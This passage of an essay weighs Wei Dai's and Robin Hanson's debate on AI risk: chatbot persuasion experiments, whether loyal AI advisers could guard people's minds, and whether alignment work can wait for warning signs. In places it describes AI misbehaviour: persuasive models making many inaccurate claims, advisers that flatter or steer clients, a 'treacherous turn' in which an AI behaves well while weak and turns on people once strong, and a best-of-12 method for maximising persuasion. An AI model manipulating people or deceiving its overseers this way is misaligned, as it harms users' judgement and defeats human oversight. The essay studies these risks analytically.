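These are large effects for nine minutes. A shift of 26 points would move an opponent from 25 to just past neutral. But about three-fifths of GPT-4o's effect had faded after a month.

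Information about the individual user added less than half a point. Increasing model size helped more, adding about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Later training could matter more than size, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence. Models that made more factual claims were generally more persuasive, but they also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

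*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a separate experiment, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,000 participants each talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the US presidential election. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. The smaller effect fits the idea that views on a famous candidate are harder to move than views on a policy people have seldom thought about, though the studies also differ in other ways.

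These experiments are very different from what Dai had in mind, because they tested whether a short chat, such as one of nine minutes, moves an opinion on policy, rather than whether years of contact change what someone cares about, and because people chose the direction of persuasion in both. If Hackenburg and colleagues' trend for size continued, a model with a hundred times the training compute of the best models in 2025 would move opinions by about 14 points, up from 10.6. They also point out that people may have fixed psychological limits on how far others can persuade them, and that it is unclear to what extent people would sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. But the newest models they tested date from the first half of 2025, and a trend among such models is weak evidence about a superintelligence that might find methods no human has thought of.

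### Would AI advisers protect people?

The AI competitors and AI advisers that Hanson predicted in 2022 might protect people's minds as well as their property. Unlike advisers, competitors don't have to be aligned to do this, because rival AIs that want a person's money or vote have reason to expose each other's tricks, as opposing lawyers do in court. This protection fails when all the rivals would gain from the same change of mind, for example if people stopped caring whether humans stay in charge.

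As with property, advisers can protect minds only if they are loyal, and that loyalty is hard to check. The taxi firm can see whether its cars arrive, but someone who relies on an AI to sort good arguments from bad has to assess it using judgement that the AI is helping to shape. Customers may be unable to tell a loyal adviser from one that flatters or slowly steers them, so demand for loyal advisers may not be enough to produce them. To protect minds, Hanson's advisers would therefore have to be very nearly the aligned AIs whose existence Dai doubts.

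Dai argued in 2018 that attackers would also have the easier job. They can measure success simply by checking whether the target now holds the desired belief. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows quite how to define the difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues' method fits the first half of that argument well. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had a chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small open model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The leading models gained much less, about 0.6 points on average.

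An AI fact-checker in the same study agreed closely with professional human ones, so an adviser defending a client could catch many false claims. But false claims did not seem to be what changed people's minds. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. An adviser that removed every falsehood might therefore leave most of the persuasive effect in place. It would also have to notice what an accurate but one-sided case left out and decide which omissions would matter to its client, which requires a good grasp of the client's values.

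Dai also noted that people with simple, fixed values would be easier to protect, because they could tell their AIs to block anything that might change their minds. People who are unsure about morality and hope to learn more can't do that without also blocking ideas they could learn from. In a contest of persuasion, they would therefore be at greater risk than dogmatists of losing their values.

History still supports Hanson's side. Governments and advertisers have far more resources than any individual and have worked on persuasion for generations, yet people mostly still think for themselves. Nobody has shown that an AI can reliably replace a person's deepest values, and the 2025 experiments fall far short of showing it. Persuasion is therefore the more speculative of the two reasons for concern.

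Its urgency depends on how soon superintelligence follows human-level AI. If the gap is long, people can study the milder manipulation of the first human-level systems and build defences. If it is short, the defences have to exist beforehand, and failure would be unusually hard to correct because people whose values an AI had changed might not see anything wrong. In the AI Futures Project's model, the waiting period that Amodei proposes would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Judging by these figures, the wait would lengthen the gap by only a few months, though the milestones don't match Dai's exactly.

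## Whether alignment work could wait for warning signs

In the comments on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Hanson argued that even if AI will eventually cause problems worth working on, people should probably wait before they start. He hardly addressed the post's four reasons. Most of the discussion under the post is about whether he was right about waiting.

### The case for waiting

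Hanson expected later researchers to know more and to have more to spend, because money saved now will grow. He added that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it, not on how long the work takes, so a large effort later can make up for a late start. He made an exception for foom, which would give few visible signs beforehand, so anyone who expects it has to prepare early. He thought speed alone wouldn't rule out waiting, as long as the warning came early enough for people to shift resources.

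He did want a few people to keep watch and alert everyone else when problems were close. He objected to calls for much more than that, and noted that researchers in most fields think their own field deserves more money. Dai replied that Christiano considered foom unlikely, thought alignment work urgent anyway, and spent his own money on other people's research. Dai himself took no pay for his work apart from a few informal prizes.

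Hanson gave a fuller version that September, when AI Impacts asked him whether it made sense to build a research field in advance. He asked them to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He said a field is worth building only shortly before someone needs it. He also worried that years of early warnings would lead the public to dismiss the danger by the time it became acute.

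The comparison works only if advanced AI is very far away. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo uses a closer comparison, which he credits to Beth Barnes. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have had a jumble of motives, but its overall concern would have been valid, and the bomb was only about a decade away.

Hanson also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. If it were going to arrive in one unpredictable lump, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance of it arriving would be half a percent each year, or nearly 10% over 20 years, and he agreed that this would justify working now. But he argued that if progress consists of many small steps, the wait might turn out 10% longer or shorter than expected, and the next 20 years would be safe.

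However, steady progress makes AI's arrival predictable only if forecasters know how far there is to go. A forecaster whose estimate of 200 years could be wrong by a factor of ten has almost as much reason to prepare as one who expects a sudden jump in progress. Hanson accepted that the arrival would look nearly random to people who knew nothing about the distance. He thought people knew more than that, because AI researchers with long and broad experience agreed that the goal was not close.

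### Money, people and elapsed time

Dai's best reply was that talent, unlike money, cannot be saved. A researcher who ignores alignment this year does not create extra researchers for later. A funder can save, but alignment will already have plenty of money once the warning signs are clear, and turning that money into qualified researchers will be as hard then as it is now. Hanson answered that if nobody can move money or talent anywhere, there is nothing to discuss. Dai agreed that people could move them to other causes, and asked which cause would be a better use of them today.

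Other commenters disputed the claim that total effort matters more than time. One pointed out that a thousand times the resources has not made science a thousand times faster, perhaps because the easy discoveries are gone, only a few exceptionally talented people matter, or large fields are hard to coordinate. Another compared alignment to general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times as fast.

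According to a rule of thumb from software, also offered in the thread, output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If alignment research worked like that, ten people working for 15 years would achieve as much as a thousand people working for five, with 33 times less labor. A late push would then be possible but extremely wasteful of labor. The rule breaks down when a small team could solve the problem with one breakthrough, as with public-key encryption. Twenty separate teams with a 5% chance each would have a 64% chance of at least one success. So Hanson could be right about some of the work. Testing and monitoring real systems probably divides well among many teams, unlike a line of theory in which each step depends on the last.

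Dai's own case for starting early did not depend on AI arriving soon. The safest approaches to alignment seemed to him to require solving hard philosophical problems, which might take a century even if people began at once. He thought that starting only after "a clear 10-year warning" would be "pretty hopeless". Hanson doubted that this philosophy would help much, and expected people to do useful work on concrete designs once they could see them. Dai saw no reason not to do both kinds of work.

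If the philosophy is necessary, Dai's argument is strong, because money is unlikely to speed it up much. But philosophers have worked on some of these problems for far longer than a century, so even an early start may not be enough. Dai partly allowed for this, since he thought the possibility also justified looking for equally safe approaches that don't need the philosophy.

Another commenter reversed Hanson's reasoning. If foom and a slow takeoff are equally likely, and a slow one would attract ten times the funding once there was evidence for it, the commenter argued, today's donors should prepare for foom and leave the slow takeoff to the reluctant donors who will come later. This supports spending now, but on different work than Dai's four reasons call for.

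### The forecast Hanson offered to bet against

Hanson asked Dai for the best argument that artificial general intelligence would come soon enough to justify a lot of effort. Dai admitted that he knew of no really good one. He said people relied on their own intuitions and on surveys of AI researchers, and he thought both were likely to be biased. To show how people were thinking, he quoted an interview in which Christiano gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20. Christiano said he was very uncertain about these numbers, and he thought people might make an irreversible mistake a year or two before labour became obsolete.

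Hanson called the numbers "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. He argued that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century, and that if the trend continued, AGI was a long way off.

The 10 years from Dai's comment end in February 2029. Human labour is not obsolete yet. But in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

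Hanson could still win a ten-year bet. Firms may need years to replace their workers with AI even after it outperforms them, and the forecasts are unstable. Before this update, even the forecaster who expected AI researchers soonest gave only even odds that they would arrive before 2029. A win would prove little, because Christiano's own estimate implied an 85% chance that Hanson would win. The claim that the forecast was crazy has aged badly, and so has the comparison with the year 1000.

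The trend in job automation may also be a poor warning sign. Hanson told AI Impacts that he would like people to track the automation of US jobs as a possible measure of AI progress. But the forecasters' main evidence in 2026 was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, and economy-wide job figures would not show that.

Hanson repeated his case in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, published in June 2022, and added that detailed knowledge of how systems do their tasks has usually been the key to controlling them. He was "honestly puzzled" that many experts rejected Yudkowsky's scenario but still considered AI risk terribly important to work on right away. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Robin Hanson—Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* complained that Hanson was giving his own argument for safety instead of engaging with the arguments for risk. The complaint is partly fair,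 since the post repeats the point about saving money without answering Dai's objection about talent.

Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, put the chance of a foom-like scenario at much less than 1%. But in a post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting roughly a decade within the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. Dai had called a decade of warning hopeless, but Hanson evidently thought it was long enough for people to deal with the problems as they appeared.

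### How much warning a slow takeoff gives

Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a year before Dai's post. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, which is still much faster than today's economy, which takes about 15 years to double. Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the world before powerful AGI exists, so he thinks a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky later called that way of putting it disingenuous.

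If Christiano is right, a slow takeoff gives people more warning, but the warning may also come sooner. The warning period might also be short. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. People who waited until the 20% mark to start serious alignment work would have about four years.

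Tom Adamczewski wrote his survey of the shift in arguments in February 2019, the month of Dai's post, and published it in May. He explains how much of the older case, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it in *Superintelligence*, depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Such a jump would leave no time for trial and error. It would also make a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Without a jump, we would expect to see less capable AIs try to deceive people and fail. This is good support for Hanson, because those failures would be the kind of warning he was counting on.

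Shah's main reason for optimism was similar. He wrote in *AN #80*, an issue of an alignment newsletter, that people would see the problems in advance. But he also thought AI risk was messier than the clean algorithmic problems that researchers tend either to solve within ten years or to prove impossible. Nobody has a precise statement of it that avoids intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something", so it may take longer.

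People may also see a problem and not fix it. A commenter on Adamczewski's survey pointed out that an early misaligned system may be hard to correct but still "aligned enough" to be useful, so its owners would keep running it. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents and bitter political disagreement over them, with some countries banning AGI research and others speeding it up. That commenter was confident only that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough.

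The events of 2026 fit both sides. OpenAI paused training after its own systems gave it cause for alarm, as Hanson would have predicted. But it mostly tightened security and monitoring, which it already knew how to do, and a warning is much less useful when nobody knows how to respond to it.

Christiano's *What failure looks like*, from March 2019, describes how people could gradually lose influence over the future to AI without any sudden takeover. Hanson took it to be about the agency problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests. He objected that research on the problem does not find it worse when the agent is smarter. Christiano replied that he had not meant an agency problem. Hanson told AI Impacts that the argument was in any case about how bad the outcome might be, and was not a reason to begin work far ahead of time. In the same interview, less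 than seven months after debating Dai, he said that people had been moving away from foom, but that he had not heard many other reasons for starting early.

### The reception of Dai's post

Dai's four reasons drew only a few short comments. One suggested that training one's concentration and awareness of the present moment would probably help secure one's mind. Ngo's list of six arguments for AI safety had left out Dai's argument about philosophy. In response, Dai had commented under Ngo's post a month earlier that he had been making the argument since the early days, "apparently not very successfully".

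Ngo's post also gives a reason to distrust lists like Dai's. If a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may be reasoning backwards from what they want to believe. One commenter who had been involved early on replied that the reasons had changed less than it seemed, because people had wanted a single AI in charge partly out of fear that competition among many would end badly. Ngo considered the change only weak evidence against the field, and that seems right. Adamczewski's complaint that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones is more serious. Dai's post is a good example, since it gives each reason only a few sentences.

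Some of the debate may also have been private. A commenter on Adamczewski's survey, probably Dai, wrote that some of its open questions had fairly obvious answers, but was reluctant to go into them because people might already have discussed them at length in private documents.

### Dai's argument for a long pause

Dai gave time more prominence in later writing. The first risk on Dai and Kokotajlo's list of AI risks is having too little time or too few resources for safety work, which an intelligence explosion or an AI race could cause. Dai made the original list in a couple of hours, and Kokotajlo became a co-author in January 2020 after offering to keep it up to date. Additions in 2021 included narrow AI that would help many people build weapons of mass destruction.

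In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai later criticised early AI safety researchers for paying too little attention to the possibility that solving alignment in time requires a long pause in AI development. He thinks at least one of several risks other than takeover will likely remain unacceptably high without a pause of perhaps several decades. One of these is the mistreatment of AIs, since working out how to treat them well may require a good understanding of consciousness. This extends his 2019 argument about philosophy. If the work takes decades, starting early may not be enough, and people would also have to slow AI down.

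In a November 2025 list of problems, Dai suggested that longer pauses may bring increasing returns because AI risk is so disjunctive, which means that safety requires solving all of the problems. Suppose there are four problems, and the chance of solving each one rises evenly, independently of the others, until it reaches certainty after 20 years of research.

| Time available | Chance of solving any one problem | Chance of solving all four |
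|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 50% | 6% |
| 15 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% |

If researchers were going to have 10 years anyway, a 90-day pause would raise their chance of solving all four problems from 6.3% to 6.9%, and a 10-year pause would raise it to 100%. The effect is weaker if one insight would solve several problems, or if most of the progress on each comes early. But even if researchers had a 71% chance of solving each problem by the halfway point, their chance of solving all four by then would be only 25%.

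By the same arithmetic, if researchers have 20 years in all and spend the first 10 watching for warning signs, their chance of solving all four problems falls from 100% to 6%, unless what they learn and save in the meantime makes them faster. To lose nothing, they would have to work twice as fast in the second decade. That seems achievable for problems that real systems make easier to study, but much less so for the philosophical ones.
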